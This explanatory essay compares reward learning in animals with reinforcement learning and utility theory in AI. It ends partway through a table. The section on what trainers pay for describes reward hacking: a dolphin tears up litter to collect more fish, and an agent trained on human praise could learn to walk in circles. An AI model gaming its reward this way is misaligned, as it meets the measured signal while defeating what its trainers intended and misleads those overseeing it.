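# Do animals trained by reward and punishment have utility functions in the same sense as AI agents trained by reinforcement learning?

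## What utility, reward and reinforcement mean

Animal trainers and AI engineers both teach by consequences. A trainer says "sit", waits until the dog sits, and gives it a biscuit. After enough repetitions, the dog sits whenever it hears the word. To train a neural network (a program with many adjustable settings) to play a video game, an engineer lets it play and runs an algorithm that adjusts the settings so that moves followed by high scores become more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning, a term from psychologists' work on animals.

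Both learners end up behaving as if they wanted something, but it is unclear what, if anything, each one wants. The dog might want the biscuit or the trainer's approval, or it might only have learned to sit at a certain sound. The network might want a high score, or to win the game, or nothing at all. Economists and AI researchers often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number or, between gambles, the one with the higher average. People who say that an agent "has" a utility function may mean that its choices are consistent, that something inside it computes values, or that it acts for the sake of an outcome it wants. A dog or a network could have a utility function in one of these senses but not in another.

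### Reinforcement in animals

The dog learns by operant conditioning, in which the consequence of a behaviour changes how often the animal does it afterwards. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied this by shutting cats in "puzzle boxes". A cat could get out and reach a piece of fish by pressing a bar or sliding a latch. Over many trials the cats generally got out gradually faster, and Thorndike concluded that they were learning by blind trial and error, without insight.

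Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) generalised this into the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while those followed by discomfort become less likely to recur. Delay weakens the effect. Thorndike wrote that a cat would quickly learn to work a box whose door opened one second after the right movement, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

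Thorndike defined satisfaction by what the animal does rather than what it feels. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. An annoying state is one that it commonly avoids or abandons. He said that a satisfying state need not be good for the animal, and gave overeating and drunkenness as human examples.

B. F. Skinner left feelings out of his definitions entirely. A reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and a punisher is an event that makes it less frequent. These changes can be measured in his operant conditioning chamber, or Skinner box, which has a lever, a feeder and a grid that can give a small shock. An experimenter controls what happens after a lever press and counts the presses that follow. The textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* explains that Skinner wanted a neutral definition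 because the same event can affect individuals differently. A roller-coaster ride is a treat for some people and a horror for others, and a belly rub works well for dogs but hardly at all for most cats.

If a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens behaviour, then "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" is circular. It is true of every animal and can't be used to predict anything. The claim becomes testable when a trainer predicts that something that has already strengthened one behaviour will strengthen a different one, for example that biscuits will strengthen rolling over because they strengthened sitting.

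None of these definitions mentions wanting. According to the psychologist Eliot Hearst, Thorndike thought animals formed only bonds between situations and responses. Loosely speaking, they came to "feel like" making a certain response in a certain place, without coming to expect anything. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) attributes a similar view to Skinner, that the link between response and reinforcer selects the behaviour, much as natural selection selects traits, and that the animal is not an intelligent selector. If so, the biscuit explains why the dog sits, even though the dog may not be thinking of a biscuit. Thorndike may well have been wrong about dogs, but showing that a reward strengthened a behaviour does not show that the animal behaves that way to get the reward.

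### The parts of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the subject as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. At each step, the learner, or agent, is in some state, such as the arrangement of everything on a game screen. It takes an action, receives a number and enters a new state. The number is the reward signal, and the rule that produces it from what happened is the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy, which Sutton and Barto compare to what psychologists would call a set of stimulus–response associations.

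A single reward is a poor guide to action, since a move that pays nothing now may open the way to a large payment later. So engineers usually score a whole course of events by its discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which the programmer usually picks. The value function estimates the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state, if the agent keeps following its policy.

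Suppose a corridor has three rooms in a row, and stepping out of the last one earns a reward of 10 and ends the game. The other steps earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, the last room has a value of 10, the middle room 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the first room 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The first room gives no reward itself, but it has a high value because it leads to one. If the first room also has a cupboard that gives a reward of 2 at once and ends the game, an agent that compares values walks past it, since 8.1 is more than 2. With γ = 0.4, the value of continuing down the corridor falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6, so the same agent chooses the cupboard. The reward function is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the best course of action by itself.

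Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because values are predictions of reward, but they add that agents choose actions based on values. Some methods, however, never estimate values. They try many policies, keep the ones that collected the most reward, vary those slightly and repeat.

Sutton and Barto also write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward. That sentence defines the problem the engineer sets, and they warn readers to keep the problem separate from the methods that solve it. These methods produce a policy that tended to collect reward during training. The further claim that reward is the trained system's utility is disputed.

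### Utility and the axioms behind it

Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. Decision theorists now commonly use the word for how much an agent wants an outcome, all its motives considered, and Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses it this way. Utility in this sense is different from welfare. If a dog badly wants chocolate, the dog's utility for chocolate is high, even though chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

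Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices reveal only the order of preferences. If a dog chooses sausage over biscuit and biscuit over nothing, we may assign the three utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 would fit its choices just as well. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944.

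Their theorem is about lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability and the probabilities add up to one. A mixture of two lotteries p and r plays p with some probability α and otherwise plays r. The theorem asks four things of an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, the agent prefers p, or prefers q, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q for the agent, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
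- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.
- Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, then it also prefers a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the mixture of q with r in the same proportions. If it is indifferent between p and q, it is indifferent between the mixtures.

Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. If a dog prefers sausage to biscuit, and biscuit to a painful shock, it must be willing to give up the biscuit for a near-certain sausage with *some* tiny risk of the shock. Independence means that a part shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them.

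Schwarz lists a fifth condition, Reduction, under which an agent is indifferent between two gambles that give the same final odds by different routes. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) needs only four conditions because it defines a lottery as a set of final odds. It formalizes the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, but its continuity axiom, as printed, is too strong because it also covers the case where q ties with p. If q is p itself, the axiom requires some mixture of p with a worse lottery to be preferred to p, which independence forbids. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy Li's axioms, so the strict preferences in the continuity axiom above are necessary.

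Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when p has the higher expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x). To measure u for a dog, we can set u(nothing) = 0 and u(sausage) = 1, and offer the dog a choice between a certain biscuit and a gamble that gives sausage with some probability and otherwise nothing. We then adjust the probability until the dog chooses each option equally often. If that happens at 40%, then u(biscuit) = 0.4.

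The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, which is why the axioms fix utility only up to u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive. If u′ = 10u + 5, for example, getting nothing scores 5, a biscuit 9 and a sausage 15. Every gamble's average is also multiplied by 10 and increased by 5, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. Squaring the original utilities keeps the three outcomes in order but represents different preferences over gambles. A biscuit drops from 0.4 to 0.16, so it now ranks below a 30% chance of a sausage, which still averages 0.3.

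Temperature works the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, because in Fahrenheit the same two readings are 68 and 50. Likewise, calling sausage two and a half times as good as biscuit, or calling an outcome's utility negative, means nothing until someone chooses a zero. Differences can still be compared, because on either scale the step from nothing to biscuit is two-thirds of the step from biscuit to sausage. Since each agent's scale has its own arbitrary unit, the theorem can't establish that the dog wants its biscuit more than a network "wants" its score.

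The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will suffer a needless loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with C. It pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again, but three pence less. Schwarz points out that an agent that foresees the whole sequence would stop after the first swap, but a rearranged sequence of offers costs even a foresighted agent a penny for nothing. This argument is about how an agent ought to choose, and an animal that never receives such offers loses nothing to them by having cyclic preferences.

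It is now possible to put the three functions side by side.

| | Input | Output | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | What just happened: a state, an action and what followed | The reward signal for that step | Supplies the number that training uses to change the policy |
| Value function | A state, or a state and an action | An estimate of the discounted reward still to come | Guides the choice of action, in learners that have one |
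| Utility function | An outcome (and, by averaging, a gamble over outcomes) | A number with an arbitrary unit and zero | Ranks outcomes and gambles by the agent's preference |

Utility and reward are directly related in one special case. An agent that actually maximised expected discounted return would satisfy the axioms, with whole histories as the outcomes and each history's return as its utility. Even this agent's utility function would depend on γ as well as on the reward function, as in the cupboard example.

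### Three senses of having a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives numerical utilities from an agent's preferences, without describing how the agent comes to choose as it does. An agent has a utility function in the *choice sense* if its choices are consistent enough that an observer can describe them as maximising one. The evidence is revealed preference, which is preference inferred from what the agent picks when it could have picked something else. Such inferences need care even with people. Schwarz gives the example of someone who takes an apple over a banana in the false belief that the banana is made of wax, so we can't infer from the choice whether they prefer apples to real bananas. It is harder still to know what a rat or a neural network takes its options to be.

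An agent has a utility function in the *computed sense* if some mechanism inside it calculates a value for each option and chooses by comparing those values. To establish this, an experimenter generally has to examine neurons or a network's internal activity.

In the *goal sense*, an agent has a utility function if it represents an outcome, wants it, and acts because it expects the action to cause it. This sense is closest to what a dog owner means when they say the dog sits because it wants the biscuit.

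An agent can have a utility function in the choice sense without having one in the goal sense. Suppose a programmer gives a juice dispenser a long table of pairs of gambles over amounts of juice, and in each pair marks the gamble with the larger average amount. The machine looks up each pair it is offered and selects the marked gamble. Its choices satisfy all four axioms, with utility equal to the amount of juice. But the machine does not represent or want future juice, and it does not compute values, because the programmer did the arithmetic beforehand.

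The corridor agent has a utility function in the computed sense because it stores a value of 8.1 for going forward and 2 for the cupboard, and chooses the option with the higher value. If those two values are all it has learned, it has no representation of what lies at the end of the corridor, so it does not have a utility function in the goal sense.

An agent can also have goals without having consistent preferences. The philosopher John Broome describes a man, Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly. Maurice acts for an outcome each time and could explain why, but his choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three destinations fits them.

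### When a utility description is empty

One objection to the choice sense is that perhaps everything has a utility function in this sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that works for any policy. Let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step and any departure from it scores less, so the policy perfectly maximises U. This holds even for a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that, whatever an agent was observed to do, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other.

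If a utility function only has to fit the behaviour, then saying that a trained dog maximises one is true but uninformative, because it is equally true of an untrained dog or a sleeping one. Shah concludes that nobody can infer goals merely from the fact that a utility function fits. Ronny Fernandez accepts this logic in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* but thinks it overlooks how long the description is and how much it predicts. A utility function for the twitching robot takes longer to write down than a plain description of the twitching, and it predicts nothing extra. A utility description is therefore useful when it is a shorter way to predict what the agent will do, which is a reasonable test.

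Shah's trick depends on what counts as an outcome. His U scores whole histories, including the agent's own actions, so no two choices involve the same outcome and no choice can conflict with another. Less extreme versions of this move are common in decision theory. Maurice Allais devised the best-known case, which Schwarz presents using an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. In the first choice, option A pays £1,000 on green or blue, and option B pays £1,200 on green only; red pays nothing either way. The second choice differs only in that red pays £1,000 either way, so A becomes a sure £1,000. Many people take B in the first choice and A in the second. Within each choice, red pays the same whichever option they take, so by independence it should not affect their choice, and no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices.

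A defender of the axioms can reply that "£0" and "£0 after turning down a sure £1,000" are different outcomes, which removes the conflict. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) treats this as a general defensive strategy and examines how well it handles several famous counterexamples. The reply is often fair, since people do care about avoidable risk. But someone who may redescribe outcomes after seeing the choices can make any agent's choices fit the axioms.

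The remedy is the same as for reinforcers. The observer has to specify the outcomes in advance, and describe them so that the same outcome can occur in many different choices. An outcome might be an amount of food, juice or money, however the agent got it. Economists commonly restrict outcomes to who owns which goods. The theory then makes predictions that can turn out false. For example, it predicts that nobody chooses in Allais's pattern, and that no mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin to decide who gets it than simply give it to one of them.

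Schwarz rejects the restriction because he wants a theory that leaves room for agents who care about fairness or risk. He argues that the unrestricted theory is still testable when there is independent evidence of what an agent wants and believes. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win and can see the board. But he admits that the unrestricted theory can make the lotteries needed for von Neumann's way of measuring utility impossible. If "handed over directly, with no coin toss" is part of the outcome, then a lottery between handing the treat directly to the daughter and handing it directly to the son is a contradiction.

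For animals and machines, the restricted version is mostly the only usable one, since a rat cannot tell an experimenter what else it cares about and a network's reports about itself may be unreliable. Researchers also tend to use it. *Risky choice* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz, 2022) tested independence in three monkeys with gambles over fixed amounts of juice or water, and *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) asked language models questions about all four axioms. The restriction makes any failure ambiguous, however. A monkey that breaks independence over juice may have inconsistent preferences, or it may care about something the experimenter left out of the description, and its choices over juice alone may not show which.

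## Who sets the reward: evolution, trainer or programmer

A programmer usually writes an AI agent's reward function. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and if the programmer swapped the signs, the same learning algorithm would produce a program that is good at losing. A dog trainer decides when the dog gets a biscuit but can't set how much the dog values it, because the dog's inherited circuitry determines that.

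This difference is easy to miss because "reward" has two meanings. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists use the word for objects and events that make an animal come back for more, and distinguish these from the reward signals that neurons produce. The number in a reinforcement learning program corresponds to the signal. So the chess program's +1 corresponds to activity in the dog's brain, and the checkmate corresponds to the biscuit.

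Two steps therefore connect sitting with learning to sit. The trainer gives the dog a biscuit for sitting, and the biscuit produces a reward signal that depends on the dog's brain and body. In an AI agent, a programmer controls both steps. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that biologists ultimately trace an animal's motivation to evolution. Even theories that derive reward from bodily needs rely on an evolutionary explanation of which internal conditions the body works to maintain.

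### Clicks and biscuits

A trainer can still make new things work as rewards. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) define a primary reinforcer as one that works without any earlier training, as food does. A secondary or conditioned reinforcer starts out neutral and becomes reinforcing after it is repeatedly paired with a primary one. Many dog trainers use a clicker, a small metal noisemaker. They first click and feed the dog, perhaps twenty times in a row. After that, they click at the moment the dog does what they want, and then feed it.

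Singh and colleagues match primary reinforcers with the reward function and conditioned reinforcers with the value function. A click is like the first room of the corridor, which gave no reward itself but led to one. The trainer has taught the dog to predict a reward from the click without changing the dog's reward function. This is why a conditioned reinforcer loses its effect if the primary one stops following it.

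Food is one of many primary reinforcers. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues argue that such curiosity appears too soon after birth, and lasts too long without any other reward, to be a learned prediction of food.

It is less clear that clicks speed up training. Gilchrist and colleagues taught shelter puppies to sit for longer and longer, to touch a cone from further away, or to touch particular wooden blocks. Some puppies got only food, some got a click and food, and some got a spoken "chee" and food. The clicker group did not do significantly better than the food-only group in any of the three experiments.

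Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, did find an advantage for the clicker. They taught 28 Labradors to find an odour and sit facing it, with a ball as the reward. The groups did not differ in the early stages, but in the last and hardest stage the clicker dogs needed 36 trials on average and the others 68. The trainer could click about one second after a correct response, whereas the ball took more than three seconds to arrive, and delay weakens learning, as Thorndike found with his cats. So a clicker may help mainly when the trainer stands too far away to deliver the ball at once.

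Lazarowski and colleagues then ran ten trials without the ball. Dogs that still heard the click signalled the odour 98% of the time. Dogs that got neither click nor ball signalled it 85% of the time, and got worse as the session went on. This fits the idea that the click itself reinforces the behaviour, but Gilchrist and colleagues mention that such results might instead arise because a session with clicks is more like training than a session without them. *Function matters*, a review of clicker research, adds that a click might also mark the correct behaviour or bridge the delay before the food. These functions are hard to tell apart in ordinary training, where the click comes soon after the behaviour and soon before the food. Laboratory experiments that separate them suggest that closeness in time to the food matters most.

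### Instinctive drift

Inherited circuitry can also make training fail. Keller and Marian Breland used operant conditioning to train animals for zoos, fairs and television, and by 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes what went wrong with some of them.

The Brelands gave a raccoon food for picking up coins and dropping them into a metal box. It managed this with one coin, although it was slow to let go. When they required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse over time, even though it brought no food.

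Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for each reward. They did so quickly at first, but after weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

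Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. An animal whose species has a strong instinctive behaviour similar to the trained one drifts towards the instinctive one, even if that delays or prevents the reward. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing can take the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands concluded that nobody can adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts and evolutionary history. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland Bailey recalls that critics, and at first Skinner, thought the pair were abandoning behaviour analysis.

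These are case reports from a business, picked from a larger set of failures, and they do not settle why drift happens. Rooting may itself be a primary reinforcer for pigs, in which case the Brelands' food was only one term in the pigs' reward function. Or objects that predict food may trigger rooting regardless of what the rooting earns. Either way, a utility function over amounts of food fails to predict what the pigs did. An observer could add rooting to the things a pig wants, but would then be redescribing the outcomes after seeing the choices.

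### What trainers pay for and what they mean

Even when instinct doesn't interfere, an animal learns to do what the trainer rewards, which may differ from what the trainer wanted. Kelly, a dolphin in Mississippi, learned to trade litter from her pool for fish. According to Hakai Magazine, she got the same amount of fish for a small piece as for a large one, and she began to hide litter under a rock and bring it out in small pieces. Soundings' *Why dolphins are deep thinkers* describes her tearing a piece off some hidden paper, collecting a fish, and going back for another piece. Her trainers wanted a clean pool, but they rewarded her for each piece of litter she brought them. AI engineers call the equivalent in machines reward hacking. According to Hakai, Kelly realised how the rewards worked and exploited them. That may be right, but it is an anecdote, and nobody seems to have tested whether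 she had a plan or had simply repeated what earned her fish.

Bad timing can have a similar effect. In the odour experiment, dogs trained without a clicker often began backing away from the target to catch the ball. The ball then reached them when they were further from the target, which reinforced keeping their distance. One dog started lifting a paw when it signalled, apparently because it had once done so just before the ball arrived.

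Trainers also use praise, but it is doubtful that they intend it as a reward. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train simulated dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The participants saw one move at a time and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

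Suppose a participant gives 0.5 for each good move and −0.5 for each bad one. A dog could follow the path part of the way, cut back through the garden to the start, and collect four praises and two scoldings, for a net reward of 1 per lap. A dog that wanted as much praise as possible could do better by circling than by going indoors. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that made a loop of this kind yield a positive net reward, and the average across the whole group was 1.2. They thought that dogs value praise, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

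Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise and scolding to communicate. A reward-maximising learner seeks the highest discounted return, but people seem to have in mind a learner that takes each response to mean its last move was "right" or "wrong". The two would behave alike if the maximiser ignored future rewards completely (γ = 0).

The fit is imperfect. Seventeen participants roughly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. They praised it less as it improved, but on the last day 24 of them still gave it more reward than punishment for walking the loop.

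The simulated dogs' moves did not depend on the feedback, so these experiments tested how people teach, not how real dogs respond to praise. They suggest that if an engineer used people's praise as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent could learn to walk in circles.

### Delivering the reward signal directly

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, found that they could reward an animal by sending electric current into its brain, without giving it food, drink or anything to play with. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and pressed a button to send quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. He and his colleagues then tested the effect in a Skinner box.

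Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would continually press a lever for only a brief pulse of current to the septal area, a region deep in the brain (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Some of Olds's rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour, and some kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

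Wiring a lever to an electrode in a rat's brain is the closest animal parallel to programming a reward. The experimenter in effect writes a reward function that gives 1 when the rat presses the lever and 0 otherwise, and no longer depends on the rat's liking for some food. However, a programmer's function is normally the agent's only source of reward, whereas the electrode adds one to those the rat already has. The current also works only because it reaches circuits that the rat inherited, and the experimenter does not control how those circuits change behaviour. And, as with the dog's biscuit, strong reinforcement does not show that the rat presses the lever in order to get the current.

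### How evolution could set a reward function

If evolution sets an animal's reward function, we might expect the animal to find reproductive success itself rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed with simulated agents why it might not. They separated the agent's reward function, r, from a fitness function, F, which scores its whole life history, h. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments in which the agent might find itself:

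r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h) | r]

The agent learns only from r and never receives F.

In their first experiment, the agents lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water contributed nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

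| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward function led to more fitness than any that depended on hunger alone. Being thirsty as well as hungry lowered the agent's reward by an extra 0.04, so the agent learned to drink. The size of this penalty mattered, because some other reward functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the agents rarely ate.

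In the second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the food appeared only in the second half of their lives. The best reward function penalized hunger less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than at most other times (−0.05). Agents therefore learned to open boxes before there was any food, which would have looked like play, and they already knew how when the food appeared.

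The winning reward functions captured what was the same in every life, for example that water helps. The agents learned what varied, such as where the water was, and stored it in their value functions. An agent that learned from fitness alone had to discover everything within one lifetime, which is probably why it did worse. Singh and colleagues chose the fitness function and had a computer try every candidate reward function, so their experiments show what selection could favour but do not simulate how selection works.

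Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, came closer to imitating evolution. Their simulated agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with little energy were more likely to die, and agents with plenty were more likely to have offspring. Each agent inherited from its parent, with small mutations, two numbers that set how rewarding food and movement were. These numbers were random at the start. The food reward evolved to be positive. The movement reward became slightly negative in some agents, as one would expect when movement uses energy, but strongly positive in others, which can make an agent too active to forage efficiently. Evolved reward functions may therefore be wasteful in ways that a programmer would correct.

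*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) describes another way reward can differ from success. Its simulated organisms can get a reward for dividing in two even when repeated division harms the population's ecology.

Some engineers now use a process like this to write reward functions. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a system at Google DeepMind in which one language model reviews a population of reward functions and proposes changes, and another writes new reward functions as short programs. A new agent then trains on each one. A reward function survives if the agent trained on it scores at least as high on it as every other agent in the population, and higher than random behaviour. In one test environment, a card table with no game to play, everything the agents learned came from rewards that the language models had written. People still wrote the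 rule for survival, so their role was closer to natural selection's than to a dog trainer's.

### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on rats

The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes have disagreed about which part of this history resembles the training of an AI. Byrnes had written about an experiment in which rats that had hated a salty taste suddenly sought it out once their bodies signalled a need for salt. He said the genome was "trying" to give the rat the goal of eating salt when short of it, and had succeeded.

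Yudkowsky objected that natural selection had favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Yet the rats ended up with no concept of fitness and, he wrote, "no coherent utility function". Instead, they got complicated machinery that makes certain imagined states attractive. People think of this as a simple goal because they share most of the machinery. He took this as a warning for AI, since a simple training target had produced something very different inside the animal.

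Byrnes replied that he was making a different comparison. He thinks of much of the brain, including the neocortex, as a general learning system, and of older parts such as the brainstem as a "steering subsystem" that sends it rewards. A programmer who had built a similar learning system would still have to write code to steer it, much as genes wire up the brainstem. He accepted that "trying" was a metaphor.

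| | Yudkowsky's comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What corresponds to AI training | Natural selection over many generations | Learning within one animal's life |
| What the process changes | The genome, and so the whole brain | The part of the brain that learns |
| What guides it | Inclusive genetic fitness | Reward from innate circuitry |
| Where the programmer stands | Outside, choosing the target of selection | In the genome's place, writing the reward system |

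Byrnes's comparison is the relevant one for a trained animal, because a dog's genome is fixed before training begins and training changes only what the dog learns. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, a reply to another of Yudkowsky's essays, makes a similar case for AI. It argues that a person's reward circuitry shapes that person's values through many small updates, as AI training does, and is therefore a better guide to AI than evolution is.

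This does not make the outcome any more predictable. The same essay says that people's values also fail to match what their reward circuitry rewards, and it denies that a reward has to represent the trainer's goal. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, which is only a step towards the goal.

Byrnes's comparison fits today's AI only loosely, because he had in mind a learning system that people would program directly, and he doubts that the brain's learning system looks much like a deep neural network. He has also since disowned much of the essay that started the exchange, although the distinction between the two comparisons does not depend on that essay.

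Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that rats do not pursue fitness, but it does not show that they lack a coherent utility function. Singh and colleagues' agents had no access to fitness either, and their reward function was a table of four numbers. A rat that knows nothing of fitness might still choose consistently among food, water and salt, and only tests of its choices can establish whether it does.

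## How a reward changes a brain and a network

A reward can affect later behaviour only by changing something in the learner. It changes the strength of connections between brain cells in a dog, and the adjustable settings, called weights, in a neural network. Engineers know exactly how a network changes because they write the rule for it. Neuroscientists have used one of these rules to explain how brains change. It has worked well, but since 2022 some neuroscientists have argued that it is the wrong rule.

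### Learning from prediction errors

Suppose a tone sounds and a thirsty mouse then gets a drop of sugar water, which produces a reward signal of 1. Let V be the reward that the mouse expects after the tone. A simple learning rule revises V on every trial:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward that arrived and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once. If V starts at 0 and α is 0.2, three trials with sugar water and one without it go like this:

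| Trial | V before | Reward | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0 | −0.488 | 0.390 |

Each drop closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the mouse learns the most from the first one. Once V is close to 1, it learns almost nothing from further drops, however much it enjoys them.

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind that helps explain why pairing two events is not always enough for learning. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* that animals that get shocks after a cue learn to freeze at the cue, but not if the shocks come just as often without it. In Rescorla and Wagner's model, the surroundings also count as a cue. Because the surroundings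 already predict the shocks, there is little prediction error left to drive learning about the other cue.

This rule ignores time. Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference rule deals with delayed rewards by adding the value of the state that comes next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has just left state s and entered state s′, and the expression in square brackets is the prediction error. In the three-room corridor, where leaving the last room pays 10 and γ is 0.9, an agent with α = 0.2 learns these values:

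| | First room | Middle room | Last room |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| After run 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 4.88 |
| After very many runs | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, only the last room gains value, because the agent gets a reward only for leaving that room. On the second run, the agent gets no reward for stepping from the middle room into the last, but the last room now has a value of 2. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and the middle room's value rises by a fifth of that, to 0.36. Value spreads backwards in this way, one room per run. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, then the earlier states were undervalued.

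When learning is complete, the errors inside the corridor are zero. Putting the agent into the first room without warning would still produce a positive error, because its expected reward suddenly rises. If the agent left the last room and got nothing, the error would be −10.

### Adjusting the policy directly

A value function changes behaviour only if the agent uses it to choose. Policy-gradient methods skip this step and change the probability of the action itself. Suppose a simulated dog can either sit or stand when it hears "sit". Its whole policy is one weight, θ (theta), which gives a probability of sitting p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). With θ = 0, it sits half the time. After each attempt, the algorithm makes this change:

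θ ← θ + α(r − b)g

The gradient, g, measures how a small increase in θ would change the logarithm of the probability of what the dog just did. It is 1 − p if the dog sat and −p if it stood. The algorithm subtracts the baseline, b, from the reward, though the simplest version of the algorithm leaves b out.

Suppose α is 1, and the dog earns a reward of 1 for sitting and 0 for standing. Without a baseline, sitting raises θ by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the probability of sitting from 50% to 62%. Standing leaves θ unchanged because its reward is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, the average reward so far, sitting raises θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Standing also raises θ by 0.25, because its reward is below the baseline, which makes standing less likely. In both cases, the probability of sitting rises to 56%.

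The baseline matters more if the engineer adds 10 to both rewards:

| Reward for sitting / standing | Baseline | Chance of sitting next time, if the dog sat | Chance of sitting next time, if it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | none | 62% | 50% |
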